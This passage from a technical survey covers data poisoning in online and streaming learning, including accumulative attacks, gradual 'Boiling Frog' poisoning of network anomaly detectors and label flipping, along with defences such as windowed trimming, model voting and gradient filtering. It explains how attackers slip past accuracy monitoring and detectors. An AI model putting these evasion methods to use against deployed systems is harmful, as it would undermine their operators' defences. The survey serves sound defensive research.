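Wang and colleagues also tried an attack from Koh and colleagues that had defeated several filters in batch learning. It did poorly online, even when they took the best result from 100 random orderings of its poisoned examples and from orderings by label. Batch attacks are therefore a weak test of an online defence. A filter that survives one may still fail against an attacker who chooses each example to suit the current model.

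### When poison outpaces learning

A fully online attacker also has to contend with the clean examples that keep arriving. The earlier comparison of an easy and a hard task shows how much this matters. In both tasks, the contamination rate is 9.1% and the only filter is a size limit of 1.

In the easy task, $x$ is either 1 or −1 and the label is the sign of $x$. If the single weight is zero or above, a poisoned example can push it no lower than −0.5, and the next clean example makes it positive again. The attacker can therefore cause at most about one error per poisoned example, which explains the 10% limit.

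In the hard task, each clean example changes only one of the 10,000 weights. The attacker's example has 1,000 non-zero features, each about 0.032 in size, which keeps it within the size limit. It targets 1,000 weights that are not yet wrong.

Ten clean examples raise the sum of all the model's weights by at most 5.2, while one of the attacker's poisoned examples lowers it by at least 15.8. For at least 60% of the first million clean examples, fewer than a tenth of the weights are zero or positive, so the model gets most of those examples wrong, which is how the attacker causes errors on at least half of the million.

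Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They used streams of 400 examples for the breast cancer data and 1,000 for the others, and poisoned a random 10% of the positions. Breast cancer diagnosis, which has only nine features, had the lowest error. The film reviews had the highest, and with the weaker filters, an attack on them could cause more errors than the number of poisoned examples. The two image tasks fell in between, although they have more features than the reviews. The researchers attribute this to the images being more alike, since the objects in them are centred and similar in size.

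The slab filter gave the best protection on all four datasets, including when the researchers doubled the poison to 20% of the stream. The error was usually lowest when the threshold kept 70% or 90% of the examples. Stricter thresholds removed so many clean examples that the model learned too slowly, while looser ones let the poison take effect faster. Trimming a complete dataset involves a similar tradeoff, but an overly strict filter does extra harm online because the model makes mistakes while it waits for enough examples.

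These results depend on a clean initial dataset that the attacker can't alter. They also cover only linear classifiers. The attackers in the fully online tests may not have been the strongest possible, because better methods were too slow or needed knowledge of future data.

### A model prepared to fail

Some defenders monitor a model's accuracy and stop training if it drops. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, showed how an attacker can get around this. The attacker first makes many small changes that hardly affect accuracy but leave the model very sensitive to a particular later batch. That batch then damages the model in a single update, before anyone can react.

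One attack targeted a CIFAR-10 image classifier that had reached 83.38% accuracy after 20,000 normal updates. After another 1,000 updates under the attacker's influence, its accuracy was still 82.09%. One more update, on a batch of 100 clean images, cut it to 27.66%. A poisoned update without the 1,000 preparatory updates cut accuracy only to 72.07%.

This result comes from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices each calculate an update to a shared model and a server adds the updates together. The attacker altered updates directly, which allows much more precise control than altering training images. Altering the update from one device out of 100 was enough, because the server limited the size of the total only after adding the updates. When the limit was 100 times stricter, the same attack left accuracy at 80.98%, but strict limits also slow normal learning.

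Pang and colleagues also simulated ordinary online learning, where the attacker could only alter images. The final update lowered accuracy by about 3 to 12 percentage points. In one test, the attacker could change each pixel by up to a tenth of its range, and accuracy fell from 81.16% to 70.13%. Without preparation, a poisoned batch with the same limit on changes lowered accuracy by only 2.86 points. The attack was weaker when the attacker could alter only 10% of the images in each batch, with drops of about 2 to 6 points.

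To see how a clean batch can do harm, let $g_{\text{batch}}$ be the gradient of the loss on that batch and $g_{\text{test}}$ the gradient on separate test data. After a small step on the batch, the test loss is approximately

$$L_{\text{test}}(\theta)-\eta\,g_{\text{test}}^\top g_{\text{batch}}.$$

The two gradients normally point in similar directions, so the product is positive and the test loss falls. The preparation moves the parameters to a place where the gradients point in opposite directions, so the same batch makes the model worse.

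A model can also become dangerously sensitive without any change in its predictions. Suppose a model predicts $uvx$ and the correct prediction is $x$, so any weights with $uv=1$ are right. An attacker who can alter the updates moves the weights from $u=v=1$ to $u=10$ and $v=0.1$ over 1,000 steps. Each step raises $u$ by about 0.23% and lowers $v$ enough to keep $uv=1$, so the predictions stay the same.

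Then a clean example arrives at $x=1$ with a value of 1.1, which includes an ordinary amount of noise. With squared loss and a step size of 0.1, this example would have moved $uv$ from 1 to 1.02 before the preparation. Now it moves $uv$ to 2.00, which doubles every prediction.

Checking one update at a time can't catch this attack, because each of the 1,000 steps leaves accuracy unchanged and the example that does the damage is genuine. The harm comes from the steps and that example together, so a defender has to compare the model with a much earlier version or examine how it would respond to further training.

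The example also suggests why altering images is less effective than altering updates. If $u$ and $v$ start out equal, any training example changes them by the same amount, so an attacker who controls only the examples can't make this change.

Examining individual images doesn't reliably help either. Pang and colleagues tried four anomaly detectors and found that images from the preparation phase evaded them more easily than ordinary poisoned images. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, explain that the attacker designs each image using the current model, so the model's outputs for poisoned and clean images look much alike. They compared the current model's output for each image with the output of a version saved earlier in training. The difference was larger for poisoned images than for clean ones, and was easier to see when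 the saved version was older.

In the same tests, the age of the older model affected the size of the difference more for poisoned images than for images from an unrelated dataset. This might help distinguish an attack from a real change in the data. But the attacker in these experiments ignored the older models, and an attacker who expected the check could try to match their outputs too.

Neither study tested iterative trimming. If the learner had stored its data, retraining from new random weights, as ITLM does, would erase the prepared weights. But the altered images would still be in the dataset, and they might not have a high loss.

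### Slow poisoning of a weekly detector

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a defence that resembles trimming more closely. A detector monitors a large computer network for unusual traffic, such as a flood of requests meant to overwhelm a website. Each week, it removes the anomalies it has flagged, refits on the remaining traffic, and uses the new model to monitor the following week.

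The detector uses principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which the measurements vary most. It treats variation in those directions as normal and flags any measurement with too large a component outside them. An attacker planning a flood can exploit this by first sending varying amounts of junk traffic along the same route. The detector then treats large variation on that route as normal and fails to flag the flood.

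Rubinstein and colleagues tested the attack on data from Abilene, a US research network. They compared attackers who added junk at random, attackers who could see the current traffic on one link and added more junk when that link was busy, and attackers who knew all the traffic in the network, including future traffic. With moderate amounts of junk, the detector began to do little better than random guessing.

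The researchers also tried increasing the junk traffic gradually over several weeks, which they called the Boiling Frog attack. It helped the attacker evade detection as often as the one-week attacks did, with far less junk traffic.

A simpler detector shows why attackers benefit from acting gradually. Suppose it flags any traffic more than 10% above the previous week's level. It would catch an attacker who doubles the traffic at once. But an attacker who increases it by 10% each week would more than double it in eight weeks without triggering an alarm, and the increase would look the same as legitimate growth at that rate.

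Removing anomalies and refitting did not prevent this. But unlike iterative trimming, the weekly detector never uses its new model to re-rank old data, so any poison it misses one week affects what it treats as normal the next. Applying iterative trimming to several months of stored traffic might therefore work better, if most of that traffic was clean.

Some detectors are harder to poison slowly than others. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied autoencoder-based detectors for industrial control systems. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce normal measurements, and the detector flags measurements that the autoencoder reproduces badly. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that these detectors, even when trained online, are more robust to poisoning than models in other fields.

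### When the attacker fails

Kloft and Laskov worked out more exactly when slow poisoning succeeds. Their attacker wants the centroid detector described earlier to accept a particular malicious web request. If the detector has a fixed-size memory and the attacker controls all the new requests, the centre moves steadily and the attack eventually succeeds.

The choice of which old request to discard makes little difference. In simulations, the centre still moved at a steady rate when the learner discarded the request most similar to the new arrival, a rule that seems safer because it keeps the memory varied. The centre moved faster when the data had more features, and with many features this rule was even less secure than removing an average point.

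The attack was also practical on real web traffic. Kloft and Laskov trained the detector on 250 normal requests and tried to make it accept one malicious request from each of 20 types. They never had to replace more than about 35% of the training data, or 88 requests, and the detector accepted some of the malicious requests without any poisoning.

The attacker's prospects are much worse with only a small share of the traffic. The earlier limit on the shift, $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii when each arrival is poisoned with probability ν, assumed that the detector learns from every clean request. For the version that returns to a safe state if it would reject more than a share α of them, the expected shift is at most

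$$\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

radii. With ν = 5% and α = 1%, this is 0.063, only slightly more than the 0.053 without rejections. If the malicious request requires a larger shift, the attack will probably fail however long it lasts. When α is close to zero, moving the centre by half a radius requires control of at least a third of all arrivals.

A gradual poisoning attack works only if the poisoned examples make up enough of the stream to outweigh the clean data that pulls the model back. This explains why slow poisoning can look unstoppable in one study and harmless in another. An attacker who controls a whole network link may be able to supply enough poisoned examples, but someone who sends a few requests to a busy website probably can't.

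### Label flips on connected devices

One recent test shows that a summary figure can make a streaming defence look better than it is. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, attacked five classifiers that learn from streaming network traffic sent by connected devices. The attacks either replaced labels with false ones or added random noise to the features. The defence was adversarial training, in which the learner adds to each training batch an extra example made with the same method as the attack.

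The table shows the accuracy of three of the classifiers under label flipping.

| Classifier | Defence | No false labels | 40% false | 100% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding Tree | none | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| Leveraging Bagging | none | 89.8% | 19.1% | 5.8% |
| Streaming Random Patches | none | 93.6% | 28.6% | 5.5% |
| Streaming Random Patches | adversarial training | 11.2% | 15.3% | 90.6% |

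Nwokoye and colleagues highlight an accuracy of 90.6%, the best result for a defended classifier when every label was false. But with no attack, the same classifier's accuracy was only 11.2%, compared with 93.6% without the defence.

The defence adds examples with flipped labels, which may explain this odd pattern. With two classes, flipping a label that the attacker has already flipped restores the correct one. The defence therefore adds correctly labelled examples when every label is false, and falsely labelled ones when every label is true. This would be useful only if the defender knew that nearly all the labels were wrong, in which case the defender could simply reverse them.

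The Hoeffding Tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrives, showed no apparent drop in performance with 40% false labels, but it may not have learned anything that false labels could damage. Its accuracy, precision and F1 score match those of a model that always predicts the more common class, if that class makes up 94.2% of the data. Random noise of up to 10% of each feature's range did much less damage than false labels to most of the undefended classifiers.

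The researchers also ran detectors that raise an alarm when a classifier's errors suggest concept drift. For Leveraging Bagging, which combines several trees, one detector raised no alarms without an attack and 15 when 40% of the labels were false. For the Hoeffding Tree, it raised 13 alarms both with and without the attack. Treating these alarms as signs of poisoning would have worked for Leveraging Bagging, but a defender using the Hoeffding Tree would have seen 13 false alarms when there was no attack.

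## Methods for trimming or limiting outliers in a stream

The most direct way to use iterative trimming on a stream is to store recent examples and trim those. The learner keeps the last $W$ arrivals, runs the full procedure on them at regular intervals, and predicts with the resulting model until the next run. Within the window, it can rank examples, reverse earlier removals and refit the model as it would on a complete dataset. Most other methods store less and lose some of these advantages.

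### How long a window has to be

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, so ε is 1%. If the attacker spreads them evenly, a window of 1,000 examples contains about ten. If they all arrive together, they can fill the whole window, and any examples left after trimming are poisoned.

The burst makes up a smaller fraction of a longer window. The table assumes that the learner cuts the stream into consecutive windows, that the whole burst falls into one of them, and that the ranking is perfect. The defender doesn't know which window contains the burst, so trimming discards 1,000 examples from every window.

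| Window | Poisoned share of the worst window | Clean examples lost per poisoned one removed | Arrivals before a sudden real change fills half the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | trimming fails | 500 |
| 2,000 | 50% | trimming fails | 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 20% | 19 | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 9 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 0 | 50,000 |

Trimming keeps the examples that fit the majority of the window, so the window has to be more than twice as long as the longest burst of outliers it is meant to handle. A real change then has to last longer than that burst before the model adapts to it. At 1,000 arrivals a day, a window of 10,000 delays the response to a sudden change by about five days, the time new data takes to fill half the window.

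For small models, the window usually fits easily in memory. A window of 10,000 examples with 1,000 features takes about 40 megabytes at four bytes per number. Retraining on the window adds more substantial computation. If the learner retrains every 1,000 arrivals and each run takes ten rounds, it processes every example 100 times, compared with once for online gradient descent.

A defender who can store the whole stream can retrain on all of it, which brings the contamination rate back to 1% wherever the burst fell. A random sample of the stream does nearly as well with less storage. The learner stores the first 1,000 examples, then adds the $t$-th example with probability $1{,}000/t$, replacing a randomly chosen stored example. After 100,000 arrivals, the sample contains about ten poisoned examples, even if all the poisoned examples in the stream arrived at once. But a burst at the beginning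 fills the sample for a while, and old examples stay in it long after the true relation has changed.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Online and Distributed Robust Regressions under Adversarial Data Corruption*, proposed a method that is closer to iterative trimming than most alternatives. It divides the data into blocks, fits each block by hard thresholding, and combines the estimates in a way that resists bad ones. An online version updates the existing estimates as new data arrives.

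Combining estimates from separate blocks of the stream helps because a burst can spoil only a few blocks. Suppose a learner trims 5% of each of 100 blocks of 1,000 examples and takes the median of the 100 fitted slopes. The burst of 1,000 spoils one or two blocks, and the median hardly moves. To spoil a majority of the blocks, the attacker would need at least 51 poisoned examples in each of 51 blocks, or 2,601 in total. The median is also slow to follow real change, because a new relation has to fill half the blocks before the median reflects it.

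### Voting between models from different periods

Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008), in *Casting out Demons*, used the same idea to clean training data for network anomaly detectors. They divided 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices and trained a separate "micro-model" on each. Each micro-model then labeled every packet in another 100 hours of traffic as normal or abnormal. The method discards a packet if the weighted share of abnormal labels exceeds a threshold $V$, and trains the final detector on the rest.

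An attack that lasts 30 hours affects only about 10 of the 100 models, so the other 90 can still vote against it. With equal votes, the method works if the share of poisoned models is below $1-V$. A low threshold $V$ therefore tolerates longer attacks but also discards legitimate traffic that only some of the models recognise.

The researchers tested two detectors on another 100 hours of traffic from each of three servers. Without cleaning, the Anagram detector caught none of the attacks because it had learned them as normal traffic. Cleaning raised its detection rate to 100%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 0.01–0.07% to 0.10–0.34%. The other detector, Payl, improved from 0% to 77% detection on one server, from 40% to 61% on another, and from 64% to 87% on the third.

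The method failed when the researchers put the same attack packet into every slice, and Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. They suggest that sites exchange their models of abnormal traffic, because an attack that appears throughout one site's data may be rare elsewhere.

This first version cleaned a stored dataset. In *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues (2009) adapted it to use a rolling set of 25 micro-models covering about 75 hours. Each new micro-model replaces the oldest. The remaining models vote again on all the stored traffic, and the system builds a new detector from the packets that pass. A packet rejected earlier can therefore be accepted later, and a rejected packet has no lasting effect on the detector. The weekly detector that Rubinstein and colleagues attacked did not re-evaluate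 old data this way.

The method needs little storage or computation. A micro-model took up 483 kilobytes on average and summarised about 11 megabytes of requests, so 25 slices and their micro-models need roughly 290 megabytes. Updates were due every two to three hours, and each took a little over six minutes on a four-core computer.

The system also chooses $V$ automatically, by looking for the point where accepting more of the disputed packets requires a much looser threshold. This resembles iTrim's search for a bend in the loss curve. On one server, the fully automatic version caught 93% of attacks, while settings chosen by hand caught 100%. On another server, both caught every attack.

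Updating made little difference over 500 hours in which the traffic hardly changed, but it mattered when the researchers switched to traffic from the same site collected months apart. A detector that never updated raised alerts on about 7% of the new traffic, while the updating version's alert rate fell back below 1%. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't distinguish a legitimate change from a long attack that slowly pollutes most of the micro-models. If a simple majority of the 25 micro-models decides, about 39 hours of poisoned traffic is enough for such an attack to succeed.

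### Learning from the best of a small group

In *Choosing the Sample with Lowest Loss makes SGD Robust*, Shah, Wu and Sanghavi (2020) applied trimming within each step of gradient descent, so the learner never has to rank the whole dataset. At each step, it draws $k$ random examples, computes their losses under the current model, and updates on the one with the lowest loss.

If the poisoned examples have the highest losses, the learner picks one only when all $k$ are poisoned, which has probability $\varepsilon^k$. With ε = 10% and $k=2$, this is 1%. But if the current model fits the poison best, the probability is

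$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k,$$

or 19% with the same numbers. A larger $k$ therefore helps a good model and harms a bad one.

For a simplified problem with one parameter, Shah and colleagues give a condition under which the learner escapes even from a start that fits the poison perfectly. All the clean examples favour one value and all the poisoned ones favour another. If κ is the ratio between the steepest and the flattest loss curves, the condition is

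$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k<\frac{1}{1+\kappa^{3/2}}.$$

With $k=2$, this allows contamination rates up to 29% when κ is 1, but only up to 5.7% when κ is 4. Raising $k$ to 3 when κ is 4 lowers the limit to just under 4%.

In neural network experiments with systematic label errors, Shah and colleagues kept the 60% of examples with the lowest loss in each small batch. The table shows accuracy on test images.

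| Dataset | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Lowest-loss selection | Training on clean examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5,000 images | 10% | 96.8% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| MNIST, 5,000 images | 40% | 72.0% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 72.3% | 77.8% | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 52.4% | 53.6% | 84.4% |

The gain is very large on MNIST with 40% wrong labels but almost disappears on CIFAR-10. Shen and Sanghavi gained 19 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the same share of systematically wrong labels. The comparison is loose because they used a different network, but their method also ranks the whole dataset and resets the network between rounds.

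None of these experiments used a real stream. The networks made 80 or 200 passes over a stored dataset, and the theory assumes that each group is a random draw from that dataset. On a stream, the obvious substitute is a group of $k$ consecutive examples. A burst of poisoned examples can fill the whole group, and the learner still has to pick one of them. *MBGDT* (2022), which drops a fixed share of each batch before the gradient step, has the same weakness. Drawing each group from a random sample of the whole stream would restore the assumption, but the learner would have to store that sample.

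Selecting the lowest loss also slows learning. Suppose the earlier model $y=wx$ starts at $w=0.8$ with a step size of 0.01, and clean points arrive in rotation at $x$ = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Ordinary online gradient descent reaches $w=0.99$ after about 40 points. Lowest-loss selection from groups of five always picks a point at $x=1$, which has the smallest residual but is the least informative, so it needs about 300 updates, or 1,500 arrivals. Noise would make the difference smaller, because the least informative point wouldn't always have the lowest loss.

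### Filtering extreme gradients

The methods so far depend on how the attacker spaces the poison. Van Erven and colleagues proved a guarantee that doesn't. They measure performance by **robust regret**, which counts only the uncorrupted rounds $S$:

$$R_T(u,S)=\sum_{t\in S}\big(f_t(w_t)-f_t(u)\big).$$

Here $f_t(w_t)$ is the loss of the learner's model on example $t$, and $u$ is any fixed set of parameters, such as the best set for the clean examples. If the regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the learner's average loss on clean examples approaches that of $u$ or falls below it.

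The filter needs an upper limit $k$ on the number of outliers. It keeps a list of the $k+1$ largest gradient sizes so far, including the current one, and rejects an example if its gradient size is more than twice the smallest entry. At least one of the $k+1$ entries must come from a clean example, so the smallest entry can't exceed $G$, the largest clean gradient size. Every gradient that passes therefore has size at most $2G$.

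For example, let $k=2$ and suppose the first three gradients have sizes 1, 3 and 2. An outlier of size 50 changes the list to 2, 3 and 50, and the filter rejects it because 50 is more than 4. A second outlier, of size 60, changes the list to 3, 50 and 60, and the filter rejects it too. A third, of size 70, changes the list to 50, 60 and 70, and the filter accepts it. The filter therefore works only if the number of outliers is limited.

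The filter also rejects some clean examples, but the smallest entry at least doubles with every $k+1$ rejections. The total cost of wrongly rejected examples therefore stays limited however long the stream runs. For online gradient descent with parameters confined to a region of diameter $D$, the result is

$$R_T(u,S)\le 2DG\left(\sqrt{T}+2k+\sqrt{k}+2\right).$$

With $D=G=1$ and 100,000 rounds, the bound is about 640 without outliers, or 0.006 per round. With 1,000 outliers it is about 4,700, or 0.047 per clean round. The bound does not depend on the order of arrival, so it covers the burst that filled a whole window.

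No algorithm can avoid extra loss proportional to $k$. Suppose the parameter is a number between −1 and 1, and a coin flip decides whether the loss in each of the first $k$ rounds is $w$ or $-w$. The loss is lowest at −1 in about half of these rounds and at 1 in the rest. An adversary then picks one half at random and declares it corrupt. The learner can't know in advance which half will count, so on average it does no better than by choosing 0. The best fixed parameter for the clean half has a total loss about $k/2$ lower.

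Drawing the data at random doesn't remove this extra loss if an adversary chooses which rounds count as corrupt. Van Erven and colleagues instead define outliers as the examples with the most extreme gradients in a fixed distribution. The extra loss then grows more slowly than the number of rounds, even if outliers make up a constant share of the stream. This result doesn't cover poisoned examples designed to avoid detection, because they don't fit the definition.

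Low regret also differs from the goal of Shen and Sanghavi's theorem, which bounds the distance to the true parameters. For example, if every clean point lies at the origin, every value of $w$ in the model $y=wx$ predicts those points perfectly, so the regret is zero even if an attacker has reversed the slope. However, regret includes the errors a learner makes while learning, which a guarantee about the final model does not cover.

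For data with random contamination, Van Erven and colleagues convert the regret bound into a bound on the excess loss of the average of the learner's models. This bound approaches $12DG\varepsilon$ as the stream gets longer. No method can guarantee an excess loss below $DG\varepsilon$, so more data can't eliminate the error, just as in batch trimming.

Later work relaxes some of the conditions. *LEARN* doesn't require the learner to know the number of outliers, but it assumes losses that curve upwards in every direction. Zhang and Cutkosky (2025), in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, remove the limit on the size of the parameters. Without that limit, earlier algorithms could suffer extremely high regret from tiny amounts of corruption. When the learner knows $G$, their bound is of the order of

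$$\lVert u\rVert\,G\left(\sqrt{T}+k\right),$$

where $k$ now measures the total amount of corruption. An unknown $G$ adds a term of the order of $(\lVert u\rVert^2+G^2)\,k$.

### Repeated filtering without stored examples

Iterative trimming improves its selection by returning to the same examples with a better model. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, get a similar benefit in a single pass. Their basic task is to estimate the mean of data with $d$ features when a fraction ε of the examples is corrupt.

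Like Sever, batch algorithms for this task repeatedly remove examples that lie far out in the directions of greatest variation. The streaming version stores a description of each filter instead of the surviving examples. A simple filter consists of a direction $v$ and a cut-off $t$, and rejects any $x$ with $v^\top x>t$. Each new group of examples passes through the existing filters, and the algorithm uses the survivors to design the next filter. It does not revisit old examples, since new ones from the same distribution work equally well. The actual algorithm gives examples partial weights, and runs for few enough rounds that the list of filters stays short.

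Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm's memory grows in proportion to $d$, whereas earlier efficient methods with comparable accuracy needed at least $d^2$. If the clean data has limited spread in every direction, about $d^2/\varepsilon$ examples give an error on the order of $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with $d = 100$ features and $\varepsilon = 1\%$ the algorithm reads a million examples but stores only a few hundred numbers. Storing the whole dataset would take 100 million numbers.

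The same method works for linear regression, because gradient descent needs only a reliable estimate of the average gradient. The number of examples, the memory and the error follow the same pattern. The attacker may corrupt features as well as labels, which the main theorem for ITLM doesn't allow. But the regression theorem assumes that the clean features are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, that the noise is normal, and that the algorithm is given ε.

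The most important assumption for a stream is that every example is drawn independently from one fixed, contaminated distribution. Under this assumption, an attacker may design the distribution with full knowledge of the algorithm but can't choose when the poisoned examples arrive or adapt them to the current model. Concept drift breaks the assumption, and so does a burst of poisoned examples, because the algorithm then fits its filter only to the poison.

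Counting corrupted sources instead of corrupted examples can help. In *Online Robust Mean Estimation* (2023), a fixed set of sensors reports in every round, and the attacker controls a share ε of the sensors. A thousand false readings from one sensor count as one corrupted source. *Robust Online and Distributed Mean Estimation Under Adversarial Data Corruption* (2022) also uses several data collectors. Each repeatedly computes a trimmed mean of its own stream and improves the estimate by communicating with its neighbours. The method needs an upper bound on the share of corrupted data.

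### Limiting the effect of each example

Some defences accept that poison will get through and try to reduce the damage. Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019), in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, combined a fast learner with a slow one. The combined prediction is

$$\lambda f_{\text{fast}}(x)+(1-\lambda)f_{\text{slow}}(x),$$

and the system adjusts λ to reduce the error on a separate validation set. Normally the fast learner dominates because it follows changes in the data. During an attack it goes wrong first, and the weight shifts to the slow one.

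In the earlier forty-point attack, the fast learner had a step size of 0.01 and fell from $w=1$ to 0. With a step size of 0.0001, a slow learner would fall only to about 0.94 on the same points. If λ is the fast learner's weight, the combination would have a slope of 0.08 with λ = 0.92 and 0.87 with λ = 0.08. But the slow learner would adapt too slowly to use alone. After a sudden real change, it would need more than 900 clean points to close half the gap, while the fast one would need about ten.

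Collinge and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with 17% poison, step sizes of 0.1 and 0.0001, and a validation set of 200 clean images. During the attack, λ shifted from 0.92 to 0.08, which reduced the damage, and it returned to 0.92 once the fast learner had recovered. The defence needs a validation set that is up to date as well as clean. After a real change in the data, an old set would favour the slow learner because that learner had not adapted. The researchers mention a rolling window of recent examples as an alternative, but poison can enter that window.

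They also tested a one-pass filter that rejects an example if the current model gives its label a probability below 10%. An attack with a concentration of 10%, meant to make a classifier confuse sixes and nines, raised the error between these digits from 12% to 25%. The filter removed this effect completely. The researchers expect it to force attackers into subtler and more persistent methods. The forty-point attack, for example, gets past a similar filter.

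Seetharaman and colleagues alter suspicious examples instead of rejecting them. After the slab filter, their defence estimates how much each remaining example would change the model's parameters. This estimate, called its influence, is

$$-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta,x,y),$$

where $H$ describes the curvature of the total loss. If the size of the influence is above the recent average, the defence changes the example's features to reduce it, and then trains on the altered example.

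The benefit depended heavily on the learning rate. The table shows accuracy on two of the six datasets when the attacker added poison equal to 10% of the clean training data. Collinge and colleagues designed the attack, and the variable learning rate is the "optimal" setting of a standard software package.

| Dataset | Learning rate | Slab filter alone | With influence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten ones and sevens | 0.01 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
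| Handwritten ones and sevens | variable | 58.4% | 92.2% |
| Breast cancer diagnoses | 0.01 | 88% | 88% |
| Breast cancer diagnoses | variable | 49% | 71% |

Against a different attack, on a banknote dataset with a learning rate of 0.09, the influence limit lowered accuracy from 76% to 58%. Accuracy on the training data also fell on a small artificial dataset without poison, from 76% to 68% with the slab filter and to 66% with the influence limit.

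The slab filter sometimes made the contamination worse. On a credit dataset with 300 clean examples and 30 poisoned ones, it kept only 130 of the clean examples. Against the simpler of the two attacks, it kept nearly all of the poisoned ones, so the contamination rate rose from 9% before filtering to about 19% after.

### Drift and poisoning together

Few methods try to handle outliers and real change at the same time. *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes one that fits a robust regression to a window and flags any example whose residual is more than 2.6 standard deviations above the average. It then waits for the next example. If that example's residual is back to normal, the method treats the flagged example as an isolated outlier. If not, it passes the flagged example to a second detector,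 which tracks whether residuals stay high. Once this second stage detects drift, the method discards the old model and fits a new one to the next window.

The delay for isolated errors is a single arrival, far shorter than for windowed trimming. Wang, Sun and colleagues report strong results when isolated outliers and drift occur in the same stream. In their introduction, they list malicious attacks among the causes of outliers, but a coordinated attacker can exploit the rule by sending a run of consistent poisoned examples, which looks like drift. If the run continues after the reset, the new model learns from a window full of them.

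Korycki and Krawczyk designed a drift detector to resist poisoning attacks. It is a small neural network that learns what the stream normally looks like, with a training procedure that reduces the effect of poisoned examples. They also proposed a measure of how much performance a detector loses as the attack gets stronger.

Ordinary drift alarms are a poor way to detect poisoning. Nwokoye and colleagues compared when one common drift detector raised alarms with when their attacks occurred. A few alarms coincided with poisoning, but most did not, and there was no clear overlap with false-label attacks.

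Attackers can also target the detector. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, attacked malware classifiers together with the tools that warn when malware has changed. Attacks on the classifiers worked differently against the detectors, so testing either one alone can be misleading. *ADAPT* (2025), which updates a malware classifier using its own predictions as labels, lists targeted poisoning as an open challenge.

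Other researchers try to prove limits on the damage an attacker can do. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) considers an attacker who watches every update and chooses each corruption in response, as in the forty-point attack. The defender's main controls are the learning rate and the strength of the penalty on large weights.

### The methods compared

The last column of the table shows which advantages of batch trimming each method recovers.

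| Method | What it stores | What it assumes | What it restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming in a window | the last $W$ examples | clean majority in every window | ranking, reversal and refitting within the window |
| Trimming in blocks (Zhang and colleagues) | the current block and earlier estimates | most blocks mostly clean | ranking within a block; protection from a few bad blocks |
| Voting between periods (Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues) | 25 small models and their traffic | attacks affect a minority of periods | comparison across periods; reversal |
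| Lowest loss in a group (Shah and colleagues) | a dataset or random sample to draw from | random groups | ranking within each group |
| Gradient filter (van Erven and colleagues) | $k+1$ gradient sizes | a known limit on the number of outliers | comparison with earlier gradients |
| Streaming robust statistics (Diakonikolas and colleagues) | a short list of filters | independent draws from one distribution; known ε | repeated filtering, on new examples |
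| Fast and slow learners (Collinge and colleagues) | two models and a validation set | a clean, current validation set | partial recovery from bad updates |
| Influence limit (Seetharaman and colleagues) | initial data and recent influence scores | clean initial data | a fixed standard for the first filter |
| Separate outlier and drift checks (Wang, Sun and colleagues) | a window and running residuals | outliers arrive singly | a decision that can wait for later examples |
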